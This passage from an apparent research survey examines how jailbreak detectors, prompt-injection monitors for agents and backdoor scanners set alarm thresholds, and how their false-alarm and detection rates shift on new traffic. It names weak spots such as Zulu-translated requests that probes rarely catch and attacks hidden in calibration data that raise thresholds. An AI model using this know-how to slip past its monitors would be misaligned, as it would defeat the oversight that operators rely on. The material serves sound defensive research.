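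The researchers chose the final score after seeing results for these five attacks, so two later tests are better evidence. In the first, the trigger was a new full-screen pattern, and IDEA caught 97.5% of triggered steps. The second used the random-position trigger on a larger agent, and IDEA caught 88.3%. The false-positive rate was below 1% in both tests.

### IDEA's clean data and its false alarms

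IDEA has to keep the clean data for each stage separate because the hidden state has 2,048 components, more than the number of steps used to estimate the covariance. Under IDEA's first-stage formula, all of those steps are therefore exactly the same distance from the mean, so a threshold based on them would be meaningless.

IDEA needs about 400 further clean steps for calibration. Half set the first-stage threshold and the expected effects, and the other half set the final threshold. With 400 steps, it caught 88.3% of attacks that used the original full-screen pattern. With 200, it caught only 71.5%, less than distance alone caught. With fewer than 200, the second half is too small to guarantee an FPR of 1%.

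IDEA's false alarms all fall on the unusual clean steps that reach its second stage. It flagged about one in seven of these (12.5% to 16.5%). This follows from the calibration, because if 5% of clean steps reach the second stage and the overall false-positive rate (FPR) is 0.7%, IDEA must flag 14% of the steps that reach it. If a new app made 20% of clean steps reach that stage and IDEA still flagged one in seven, the overall FPR would rise to nearly 3%. People who use unusual apps would also receive far more false alarms than average.

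Moving to another app doesn't necessarily cause this problem. In the main tests, the FPR stayed below target on apps that were new to the monitor, and it was no higher on apps that were also missing from the agent's training data. But all these steps came from one collection of Android tasks, so steps from different apps may have had more in common than one would expect.

Six changes to the screenshots, including image noise, inverted colours and a harmless banner, also left the FPR between 0.5% and 0.9%. None of them increased the share of clean steps that reached the second stage, so they did not test the kind of change most likely to raise the FPR. In a less strict test on three larger agents, the FPR was between 1.2% and 2.3%, and was highest for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, where 9.6% of clean steps reached the second stage.

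## Alarm thresholds on new benign traffic

Five studies from late 2026 measured the kind of failure that Min and colleagues reported for LCF. Each calibrated a detector's threshold on one set of harmless inputs and counted false alarms on another. With a target false positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was usually above 10% and reached 79.5% in the worst case. Resetting the threshold on local traffic brought the rate back to about 5%, but some detectors then caught very few attacks.

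### Five tests of calibration transfer

Tehabsim and colleagues ran the broadest test. For each of four language models, they calibrated five jailbreak detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then ran them on prompts that real users had typed into chatbots. One detector was MTK, and another was a linear probe, which scores a prompt by a weighted sum of the components of its hidden state. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, HiddenDetect checks the hidden states for signs of refusal, and the fifth detector measures how improbable the text is.

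A probe trained on one language model doesn't fit another, because the two models represent text differently. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested whether a rotation can adapt a probe from one model's hidden states to another's. They set a threshold on harmless prompts from xTRam1, a prompt-injection dataset, and counted false alarms on the safe prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous but aren't, like a question about how to kill a Python process.

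Some requests are harmful only when paired with certain pictures. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food, but not if the food has spoiled. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to flag such cases on one benchmark, then applied the probes and their thresholds to another. They did this in both directions between VSCBench and MSSBench, using four layers from each of two vision-language models.

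The other two studies concern agents. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used a probe to monitor an agent built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B as it worked through AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the output of the agent's tools. The probe uses the agent's hidden state just after it receives such an instruction to predict whether the agent will carry it out. A false alarm is therefore one raised when the agent goes on to ignore the instruction.

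In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a guard against instructions that spread from one email agent to the next. DonkeyRail measures how much an agent's reply overlaps with the records the agent retrieved, and flags replies that copy too much. Xiao calibrated it on 192 legitimate replies, allowing at most three alarms (1.6%), then tested it on 192 others, for which the requests had new wording and the records had a new format. Two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, each wrote a full set of replies, and Xiao set a separate threshold for each model.

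In the table, ranges cover the different models and layers in a study.

| Detector | Calibrated on | Tested on | Target FPR | Realised FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (Tehabsim and colleagues) | Dolly | ToxicChat (real users) | 5% | 12.4–19.8% | 76.5–95.4% |
| GradSafe (Tehabsim and colleagues) | Dolly | ToxicChat (real users) | 5% | 7.8–30.4% | 74.4–85.6% |
| Probe trained on the same model (Alpman and Altun) | xTRam1 | XSTest | 5% | 27% | – |
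| Probe moved from another model (Alpman and Altun) | xTRam1 | XSTest | 5% | 31% | – |
| Image-and-text probe (Zhang and colleagues) | VSCBench | MSSBench | 5% | 1.7–13.6% | – |
| Image-and-text probe (Zhang and colleagues) | MSSBench | VSCBench | 5% | 55.0–79.5% | – |
| Agent probe (Gao) | 100 AgentDojo cases | 75 other AgentDojo cases | 5% | 0% | 5.3% (2 of 38) |
| Agent probe (Gao) | 100 AgentDojo cases | 75 other AgentDojo cases | 10% | 18.7% | 52.6% (20 of 38) |
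| DonkeyRail, Luna (Xiao) | 192 replies | 192 replies to new requests | Under 2% | 7.8% (15 of 192) | 5.3% (1 of 19) |
| DonkeyRail, Sol (Xiao) | 192 replies | 192 replies to new requests | Under 2% | 35.9% (69 of 192) | No successful attacks |

### Harmless inputs that resemble attacks

The FPR rises when new harmless inputs score closer to attacks than the calibration inputs did. Real users' prompts are messier than curated instructions. In the study by Tehabsim and colleagues, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% FPR target on each of two sets of real prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat. MTK's FPR on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%.

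Chance explains little of this. Even with matched data, a threshold estimated from 200 prompts could plausibly give an FPR of up to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. When the researchers calibrated MTK on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts, its FPR was lower than with Dolly. Removing the WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little, so a few mislabelled attacks were not the cause either. Thresholds set on either collection of real prompts worked better on the other than thresholds set on Dolly, though not perfectly.

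MTK and the linear probe raised too many false alarms partly because 300 of their 800 benign reference examples came from Dolly, as did the calibration set. These detectors therefore scored other Dolly prompts as unusually normal, which made the threshold too low. A defender can avoid this by taking the calibration set from a different source than the reference examples. But the overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the detector that measures improbable text uses no reference examples and still had an FPR of 12.2% to 17.4% on ToxicChat.

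The XSTest result has a similar cause. The probe that Alpman and Altun moved between models flagged 31% of the safe prompts, but a probe trained directly on the target model still flagged 27%. Most of the excess therefore came from the calibration prompts rather than the move. XSTest is an extreme case because its safe prompts are designed to provoke false alarms, and few services would receive only prompts like these.

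Swapping the calibration and test data can give a very different false positive rate (FPR). Thresholds set on VSCBench gave an FPR of at most 13.6% on MSSBench, while thresholds set on MSSBench gave at least 55% on VSCBench. The swap isn't exact, because the two directions also use probes trained on different benchmarks. Still, if a threshold set on one dataset works on another, a defender can't assume that the reverse would also work.

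With DonkeyRail, the harmless inputs resembled attacks because users had asked for copying. Half the replies in Xiao's test quoted a record or reused a template, as requested. At its default threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged every reply that did this correctly. Calibration raised the threshold high enough that none of the 192 calibration replies set off an alarm, but some new replies still did.

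Sol probably had more false alarms than Luna because it followed instructions better. It copied the requested text in full in 93 of 96 replies, while Luna did so in 30 of 96. A defender who calibrates on one model's replies and then switches to a more capable model could therefore see the FPR rise even if users keep making the same requests. The wording and the record formats changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

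### More chances for a false alarm

A target FPR is meaningful only if the defender has decided what counts as one case. Suppose a monitor checks an agent $n$ times during a harmless task, and each check has a probability $p$ of raising a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If each check has a false positive rate (FPR) of $p=5\%$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. Any one of these alarms interrupts the user, so the per-check FPR can understate the disruption.

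Gao dealt with this by running each AgentDojo case ten times and calibrating on the highest score among the attempts in which the agent behaved safely. The resulting threshold had a target FPR of 10% but flagged 14 of the 75 test cases (19%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a result this high would have been only 0.17%. Both sets came from AgentDojo, so a change of tasks within one benchmark seems to have been enough to nearly double the FPR. With only 75 cases, the true rate could be between about 11% and 29%.

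False alarms can also mainly affect one group of users. In the same experiment, a monitor that used text instead of hidden states had an overall FPR of 2.7% at the stricter setting, but both of its false alarms were on tasks involving the messaging app Slack, where the FPR was 14.3%.

Longer inputs create a similar problem for probes that score every token and keep the highest value. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose their thresholds on short prompts, and the harmless ones were unrelated to coding. They then tested the probes on harmless coding prompts, some of them padded with code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. One probe that relied on the highest values flagged 1.1% of the short coding prompts but 82.1% of the long ones.

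Averaging over the whole prompt avoids this problem but can miss long attacks, because harmless code dilutes the signal. A probe that took a weighted average over all the tokens flagged none of the long harmless prompts but missed 87.9% of the long attacks. The researchers instead selected a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It flagged 0.7% of short coding prompts and 1.2% of long ones, and missed only 3.0% of long attacks. How well a threshold transfers therefore depends on both the calibration data and how the detector combines its measurements.

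### How many clean cases a threshold needs

Even with perfectly matched data, a defender needs a minimum number of clean cases to be confident in a threshold. Let $t$ be the score that a clean case exceeds with probability $\alpha$, the target FPR. The defender has $m$ independent clean cases and takes the most cautious threshold that the data can justify, which is the highest of their scores. The realised FPR will be too high only if all $m$ scores fall below $t$. Each does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so the probability of an unsafe threshold is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that probability at or below $\delta$, the defender needs

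$$(1-\alpha)^m\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)} .$$

At 95% confidence ($\delta=5\%$), the formula gives 58.4 for a target of 5%, so the minimum is 59 cases. For a target of 10%, it gives 28.4, so the minimum is 29.

The exchangeability argument needs only 19 calibration cases for a target of 5%, because it limits only the average false positive rate over possible calibration sets. More cases are needed to ensure that at least 95% of possible calibration sets give a rate of 5% or less.

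Cisco, which makes security software, advises customers to use more data than either minimum. Its rule of thumb is about $16/p$ benign samples for a target FPR of $p$. This should estimate the rate to within half its value with 95% confidence. The rule follows from the standard error of a small proportion, which is roughly $\sqrt{p/n}$ for $n$ samples. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to $p/2$ gives $n\approx15.4/p$.

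| Target FPR | Minimum to meet the target on average | Minimum for 95% confidence | Cisco's rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 160 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 320 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 16,000 |

A defender who uses the minimum of 59 clean cases misses more attacks than necessary, because the threshold has to be at the highest score, which gives an average FPR of only 1.7%. Another of Gao's tests had 372 clean cases, so the threshold for the same target could be at the twelfth-highest score, with an average FPR of 3.2%. With more clean cases, the defender can use more of the permitted false alarms to catch more attacks, with the same confidence.

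The calibration cases must also be independent. Xiao's 192 calibration replies answered only 24 differently worded requests, each applied to eight records. If replies to the same request behave alike, the set provides little more evidence than 24 independent cases. That is too few to certify a false-alarm target of 10%, and a target of 2% needs 149. In an earlier experiment where the calibration and test replies shared request wording, the calibrated threshold raised no false alarms but missed all 13 successful attacks.

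In Gao's test on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of tasks in business software, the calibration set contained many steps from browser sessions but only 23 independent clean tasks, fewer than the 29 needed for a target of 10%. Gao's method therefore set no threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao points out that it would be wrong to report this as an FPR of zero.

Having enough cases doesn't protect against a mismatch. Gao's threshold for AgentDojo easily met the requirement, with 95% confidence that the FPR would be at most 8.9% on cases from the same source, but the FPR on the test cases was 18.7%. The same procedure worked on two other datasets. With target FPRs of 5% and 10%, a probe that recognises high-stakes requests had FPRs of 1.0% and 2.0%, and one that predicts whether a model will refuse a request had FPRs of 1.8% and 8.7%. About a fifth of the second probe's test requests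 had also appeared in its training data, but leaving them out gave similar rates of 1.8% and 6.4%.

### Recalibrating on local traffic

When a threshold set on unrelated data raises too many false alarms, it can be reset on harmless inputs from the service itself. Alpman and Altun did this for XSTest by repeatedly splitting its 250 safe prompts in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The average false positive rate was close to 5%, as exchangeability implies for any score.

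The quality of the score then determines how many attacks the detector catches. At an FPR of about 5%, the probe moved from another model caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts, and the probe trained on the same model caught 86.0%. Both use the direction from the average harmless hidden state to the average harmful one. A moved probe based on logistic regression caught only 50.7%, though local calibration gave it the same FPR.

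Tehabsim and colleagues found a larger loss when they reset thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on 500 others. The table gives their results for the linear probe, with the TPR averaged over twelve kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | FPR, Dolly threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 4.0% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
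| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 3.0% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 2.8% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | about 5% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Recalibration didn't make the probe worse at telling attacks from harmless prompts. A defender could get the higher TPR only by flagging between an eighth and a fifth of real users' prompts. On Llama-3 and Mistral, the new threshold was slightly stricter than necessary, so a little of the TPR loss on those two models was avoidable.

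The averages hide large differences between attacks. After recalibration on Llama-2, MTK caught 93.6% of jailbreaks from AutoDAN, a method that evolves prompt templates, but only 3.4% of harmful requests translated into Zulu. Detection fell further at a stricter target FPR of 1%, where none of the four detectors that read a model's internal signals averaged a TPR above 41.6% on any of the language models. At that setting, MTK caught only 17.4% of attacks on Llama-3, despite an average AUROC of 0.962.

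Recalibration can also increase the TPR if the borrowed threshold was too high. On Mistral, HiddenDetect with a threshold set on Dolly flagged only 2.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts and caught 3.7% of attacks. Recalibration raised the TPR to 9.4% and the FPR to 7.2%. The detector was still of little use, but its low FPR with the Dolly threshold had been misleading because that threshold was too high for the new traffic.

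In the study by Zhang and colleagues, resetting the threshold cut the FPR from as much as 79.5% to between 4.2% and 5.1%. They set and tested the threshold on the same harmless examples, so this result was practically guaranteed. Their tests without a change of benchmark provide better evidence because they used separate calibration examples and unseen images. The FPR in those tests was 2.2% to 6.7%.

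Recalibration, however, left the probes moved between benchmarks with a TPR of only 6.4% to 14.4%, not far above the 5% expected from random flagging. Even when Zhang and colleagues chose the best possible threshold using the test labels, which a defender wouldn't have, the TPR reached only 6.9% to 14.8%. Probes trained on the new benchmark caught between 30% and 41% of harmful cases with unseen images. Changing the threshold couldn't fix the moved probes because they had largely lost the ability to rank harmful cases above harmless ones, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.67.

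The probes may have learned which kinds of picture one benchmark labels as harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that probes given only the picture, without the request, had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 on unseen images from the same benchmark. A probe that relies on this pattern could work well on one benchmark and fail on another with different pictures. A defender can detect this problem only by testing on some labelled attacks, because the TPR can't be measured on harmless traffic alone.

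### Why local traffic has to be clean

Recalibration treats every input in the calibration set as harmless, so undetected attacks push the threshold up. Suppose a defender collects 1,000 recent prompts and sets a threshold that ten of them exceed, for a target FPR of 1%. If the 20 highest-scoring prompts are attacks, the threshold falls in the middle of the attack scores, and the detector misses half of such attacks. Its FPR on harmless prompts is zero, so the defender sees no sign of the problem.

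The lower the target FPR, the fewer attacks in the calibration data it takes to push the threshold too high. Two attacks in 1,000 prompts would have little effect on the threshold for a 5% target, but could make the threshold for a 0.1% target much too high, because it depends entirely on the highest one or two scores. Removing the prompts that the detector scores highest is not a good solution, because it would also remove unusual but harmless prompts and leave the threshold too low for later prompts of the same kind.

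Someone therefore has to check the traffic by other means. 0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, a guide to the company's own jailbreak detector, advises customers to label a few hundred of their prompts as attacks or harmless. It recommends at least 100 of each and preferably 1,000, and warns that a threshold tuned on a public benchmark will not transfer. Labelling attacks also lets the customer measure the TPR, but finding them takes a lot of work when they are rare. If attacks made up 0.1% of prompts, finding 100 would mean searching through about 100,000 prompts.

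A clean sample also goes out of date. 0DIN advises recalibrating about once a quarter and after every detector update. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which concerns classifiers that monitor changing traffic, proposes refitting the monitor on recent labelled data whenever an alarm indicates a shift. It acknowledges that calibration between refits is still only an assumption.

### Thresholds that held up

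Some detectors built for production have kept a low false positive rate on traffic unlike their calibration data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that reads a language model's hidden states at every token to detect help with cyberattacks. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, many of which concerned legitimate security work. On a matched test set, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations and detected 93.1% of the harmful passages.

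With the threshold unchanged, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, even though some were very long and gave it many chances to raise an alarm. It flagged 5.7% of 750 harmless security requests and caught 78.7% of harmful ones. A stricter threshold, with a target false positive rate of 1%, transferred less well to the security requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones.

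This threshold probably held up because the calibration data was harder than most of what came later. About half of the validation conversations came from real deployments, and many of the harmless ones resembled attacks. Dolly's instructions, by contrast, are tidier than real traffic. A defender who can't match the deployment distribution can therefore limit false alarms by calibrating on the most suspicious-looking harmless inputs available, though the resulting threshold will be higher than ordinary traffic needs. A service that handled only ordinary coding sessions could lower it considerably, catch more attacks and still flag fewer than 5% of its users' sessions.

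Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, also had thresholds that transferred well to ordinary traffic. They chose these thresholds by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, so there was no fixed target FPR to exceed. Their selected probe was less reliable on harmless requests about cybersecurity, flagging 6.7% of single prompts and 11.5% of longer conversations. The researchers considered occasional false alarms on such requests acceptable, but a company that serves security professionals might not.

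A second detector can limit the effect of errors in the first detector's threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a lightweight probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the whole system refuses only 0.05% of production traffic. If new kinds of harmless request doubled the share sent to the second stage, the system would use more compute, but most of the affected users would notice nothing as long as the second classifier still classified their requests as harmless.

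## Defences that use synthetic data or none

A defender without local traffic or a suitable public dataset can generate substitute data from the suspect model or use none. Two scanners built this way have matched or beaten scanners that use real clean images, although both still need some real reference data or models. Defenders who try to remove a backdoor instead of detecting it face the same choice. One repair method removes most backdoors using unrelated photographs, but another does badly with them and works better with synthetic images.

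### FreeEagle's artificial features

In *FREEEAGLE*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present a scanner for model-sharing websites, which often receive models without any validation images. The scanner, FreeEagle, splits a classifier in two at an intermediate layer. The first part extracts features from an image, and the second part, $M$, turns those features into class probabilities. Fu and colleagues reason that in a backdoored model, the trigger's features must override those of other classes in $M$, which should leave a slight bias towards the attacker's target class even when no trigger is present.

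FreeEagle measures this bias by inventing the features. For each class $c$, it starts with a random list of feature values $r$ and adjusts them to minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(M(r),c\big)+\lambda\lVert r\rVert_2 ,$$

where the cross-entropy loss CE falls as $M$ becomes more confident in class $c$, and the second term keeps the values small. FreeEagle then records the probability that $M$ gives to every other class. Let $v_c$ be the average probability that class $c$ receives from the other classes' artificial features. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the lower and upper quartiles of these averages, the raw score is

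$$S=\frac{\max_c v_c-Q_3}{Q_3-Q_1}.$$

The score is 3 for quartiles of 0.001 and 0.003 and a maximum of 0.009. The standard of comparison is the model's other classes, as in the method by Xiang and colleagues.

Naturally similar classes can also raise the maximum in a clean model. A clean CIFAR-10 model, for example, tends to assign its artificial dog partly to the cat class. In one example, a clean model scored 0.96 and two backdoored models scored 3.68 and 0.40. FreeEagle therefore uses the distance between $S$ and a typical clean value, which Fu and colleagues set at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones. They set the alarm threshold using 30% of the clean and backdoored models in each test, so a website with no data would still need to obtain models known to be clean or backdoored.

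These models matter because the threshold doesn't transfer well. With a separate threshold for each of 26 combinations of dataset, architecture and backdoor, the TPR ranged from 62% to 100% at an FPR of about 5% or less. With one threshold for all 26, the TPR was 65%, lower than in 25 of the separate tests. That was still higher than for four detectors that used real images, which caught 14% to 33% of the backdoored models under the same conditions.

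Real images did help against simpler backdoors, whose triggers work on pictures of every class. A detector with real images beat FreeEagle in five of 12 such tests, including all four with a blended trigger. FreeEagle did better in all 12 matching tests in which the trigger worked only on certain classes. It also needs enough classes to estimate the quartiles. Against blended triggers that worked on every class, its true positive rate was 99% on GTSRB, which has 43 classes, and 73% on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

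### DISTIL's generated triggers

*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) generates candidate triggers with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture through a series of small steps. For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, the suspect model $f$ steers each step. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance that the diffusion model would normally use to draw the next picture from the current one, $x$, DISTIL changes the mean to

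$$\tilde\mu=\mu+\Sigma\,\nabla_x\log\frac{f_t(x)}{f_s(x)}+\lambda\eta .$$

The middle term moves the picture towards something that $f$ assigns to $t$ and not to $s$, and $\eta$ is random noise. A direct search over pixel values often finds fragile patterns that fool clean models too. The diffusion model limits the search to patterns that resemble real images, and the noise makes fragile ones less likely. DISTIL accepts the final pattern if $f$ gives class $t$ a probability of at least 0.95, and otherwise tries again, up to five times.

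To score a pattern $\delta$, DISTIL adds it to held-out clean images of the source class and calculates

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f_t(x+\delta)-f_s(x+\delta)\big].$$

The model's score is the highest value over all pairs of classes. DISTIL needs no clean images to reconstruct a trigger, but it does need them to score the trigger. It also relies indirectly on a large amount of unrelated data, because the diffusion model it uses was trained on about 64 million images.

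On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, DISTIL's accuracy averaged 88.5%, which was 7.1 points above the next best scanner, BTI-DBF, and about ten above TRODO. On TrojAI's object detectors, it reached 63.7%, 9.4 points above the next best scanner. The other scanners there were at best slightly more accurate than guessing, so DISTIL's gain is meaningful, but a buyer could hardly rely on 63.7% accuracy.

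DISTIL's advantage was less consistent on TrojAI's classifiers. K-Arm, an older scanner that searches for triggers using clean images, beat DISTIL in three of six rounds. DISTIL's average was higher, 81.5% against 80.1%, only because of round 11, where it scored 80.4% and K-Arm 61.7%. The comparison included TRODO but not TRODO-Zero, the version that uses unrelated images, so it doesn't directly test generated data against OOD data.

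The paper also varied DISTIL's components. The table gives the average accuracy over the same six rounds.

| Version of DISTIL | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 81.5% |
| Real clean images added to the trigger search | 83.7% |
| Diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 79.7% |
| Diffusion model trained on LSUN, a collection of scenes | 76.5% |
| Fixed settings, not tuned on TrojAI's training models | 75.9% |
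| Direct pixel search with real clean images, no diffusion model | 65.9% |

At this stage, tuning the settings on TrojAI's example models gained 5.6 points, while using real images improved the search by only 2.2. The last row shows that real data can't make up for a poor search method.

### Repairing a model with unlabelled images

Repair often relies on clean data too. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), the defender copies the suspect model, replaces some of the copy's weights with random values and trains the copy to imitate the original, a method called knowledge distillation. The random values weaken the backdoor in the copy, and training on ordinary pictures should not restore it, because the original behaves normally on them.

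The shares of weights replaced range from 1% in the first layers to 27% in the last large blocks, for about 20% overall. Early layers detect general features such as edges, and resetting them did more harm to normal behaviour than to the backdoor. The copy then learns to match the original's class probabilities. If $z_k(x)$ is a model's raw score for class $k$, and $T$ is a constant that controls how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes, training minimises

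$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{original}}(x)\,\|\,p^{\text{copy}}(x)\big),\qquad p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}} .$$

Training the copy to match the original model's outputs requires no labels, so the pictures don't have to belong to any of the model's classes. The original might assign a photograph of a fox probabilities of 60% dog, 30% cat and 10% deer, which gives the copy information about all three classes. With Tiny ImageNet pictures, using only the top class instead of all the probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8%.

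Pang and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 models with 2,500 images from CIFAR-10, GTSRB or Tiny ImageNet, and also with a more varied set of 20,000 ImageNet images from 1,000 classes. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class), followed by accuracy on clean images.

| Attack | Before repair | CIFAR-10 (ID) | GTSRB (OOD) | Tiny ImageNet (OOD) | Varied ImageNet set (OOD) |
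|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% / 92.8% | 3.0% / 92.2% | 11.3% / 81.2% | 4.5% / 91.2% | 3.0% / 92.4% |
| Blended | 100% / 94.5% | 4.9% / 93.2% | 6.7% / 82.4% | 61.8% / 92.9% | 11.9% / 93.7% |
| Input-aware | 91.4% / 87.5% | 2.0% / 86.4% | 1.6% / 81.9% | 1.5% / 86.0% | 1.5% / 86.8% |
| Label-consistent | 99.6% / 94.5% | 1.8% / 93.2% | 3.5% / 84.5% | 2.0% / 92.8% | 1.5% / 93.7% |
| SIG | 95.1% / 93.7% | 0.9% / 92.6% | 1.0% / 81.5% | 14.6% / 91.9% | 17.8% / 92.9% |
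| WaNet | 97.2% / 93.5% | 9.9% / 92.1% | 83.9% / 84.1% | 7.6% / 91.6% | 22.6% / 92.5% |
| Average | 97.2% / 92.7% | 3.7% / 91.6% | 18.0% / 82.6% | 15.3% / 91.1% | 9.7% / 92.0% |

Unrelated pictures clearly failed in two cases, WaNet with traffic signs and Blended with Tiny ImageNet. They only partly worked in several others, including SIG, whose trigger is a faint pattern of stripes. Tiny ImageNet still did better on average than ordinary fine-tuning on labelled in-distribution images, which left an average attack success rate of 21.3%, mostly because it hardly affected the label-consistent attack.

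Adding more OOD data sometimes weakened the defence. Attack success rose for Blended, SIG and WaNet as the number of pictures from Tiny ImageNet or the varied set grew. Pang and colleagues suggest that some internet photographs contain slight noise similar to these triggers, so the original model passes on part of its backdoor through them. With the total fixed at 2,000 pictures, attack success tended to fall as the number of classes increased.

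### Why repair tolerates different data

A detector's alarm threshold depends on how often clean pictures receive high scores, so calibrating it on unrelated pictures can set it too high or too low. Distillation trains a second model on the original model's answers, and each answer shows how the original behaves even if the picture would rarely appear in use. The pictures still need to activate the features that the original model relies on without triggering the backdoor.

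This explains why using traffic signs lowers accuracy by about ten points. Few traffic signs show how a model recognises fur or wings, whereas many Tiny ImageNet images do. Repairing a model with mismatched data therefore reduces accuracy or leaves the backdoor in place, but doesn't cause a stream of false alarms. A defender with a few labelled images can measure the loss of accuracy, but a surviving backdoor is harder to notice because the defender doesn't have the trigger.

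### Stand-in images from model inversion

Other repair methods depend more on the data. In 2022, Chen, Zeng and colleagues, in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, studied one called I-BAU, which looks for a single perturbation $\delta$ that makes a model misclassify many clean pictures, and then trains the model to resist it:

$$\min_\theta\max_\delta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

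This method needs a correct label $y_i$ for each picture. Chen and colleagues generated labelled substitutes by model inversion, which reconstructs pictures like those in a model's training set. They took an image generator trained on a public dataset and searched for inputs that make it produce realistic pictures that the suspect model assigns to a chosen class.

One set of reconstructed traffic signs looked almost perfect, but repairing the model with them left an average attack success rate more than ten times as high as repairing it with real training images. Chen and colleagues identified two reasons why the realistic images worked poorly. Small perturbations to these images easily changed the model's answers, so I-BAU found those perturbations instead of the trigger. The images also had larger loss gradients than real training images, so training on them changed the weights more and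 damaged normal behaviour.

Their method, FRED, adds a penalty for each problem. If $G(z)$ is the picture that the generator makes from input $z$, the penalties are

$$-\cos\big(f(G(z)),\,f(G(z)+\delta)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\big\lVert\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(G(z)),y)\big\rVert_1 .$$

The first favours images whose classification stays the same under a perturbation, and the second favours images that the model already fits well. The next table gives averages over eight attacks on GTSRB models. The OOD images were Chinese traffic signs, which Chen and colleagues also used to train FRED's generator. CLP uses no images and removes parts of the network that react too strongly to small input changes.

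| Data for repair | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None needed before repair (original model) | 99.8% | 97.1% |
| Real ID images | 4.5% | 96.6% |
| Real OOD images | 32.0% | 63.2% |
| Model inversion without the penalties | 21.9% | 88.1% |
| FRED | 7.1% | 93.0% |
| No images (CLP) | 29.3% | 67.8% |

Here the synthetic images worked much better than the unrelated real images from which they ultimately came, probably because of how the images were labelled. Chen and colleagues labelled the Chinese signs with the suspect model's own predictions, which left some classes with few or no pictures. Pang and colleagues avoided this problem by using probabilities. CLP's results varied widely around its average. It worked well on several attacks, but on WaNet it left a model with 1% accuracy and the backdoor intact.

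FRED's results still depend on the data used to train its generator, but data closer to the defended model's own did not always work better. On CIFAR-10 models with one attack, a generator trained on Tiny ImageNet gave an attack success rate of 2% and a clean accuracy of 89%. One trained on Caltech-256 gave 24% and 80%, even though Caltech-256 was slightly closer to CIFAR-10 by the paper's measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that Caltech-256 was too small to train the generator well. Adding a few real images also helps a lot. On the same kind of model, one in-distribution image per class plus 20 synthetic ones gave an attack success rate of 1% and a clean accuracy of 85%, slightly better than 20 in-distribution images per class.

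### What later work found

Stand-in pictures made by model inversion might contain the trigger. Chen and colleagues found no triggers in their reconstructions, and proved that a properly trained generator that had seen only clean data should not produce them. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* that other synthetic data is less safe. They studied methods that train a small new model to imitate a larger one. Some of these methods generate the pictures on which the two models disagree most. If only the larger model has a backdoor, pictures containing the trigger tend to make the two disagree, so the generator may rediscover the trigger.

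Real OOD data could also pass on the backdoor. When Hong and colleagues used patches cut from one large photograph, attack success in the student was 99.6% for one trigger and 100% for another, compared with 4.3% and 11.1% for clean ID images. They chose these two triggers because the backdoors transferred readily. A single photograph also offers much less variety than the thousands that Pang and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result shows that images without a trigger can be unsafe for distillation, because the original model's outputs can carry traces of the backdoor.

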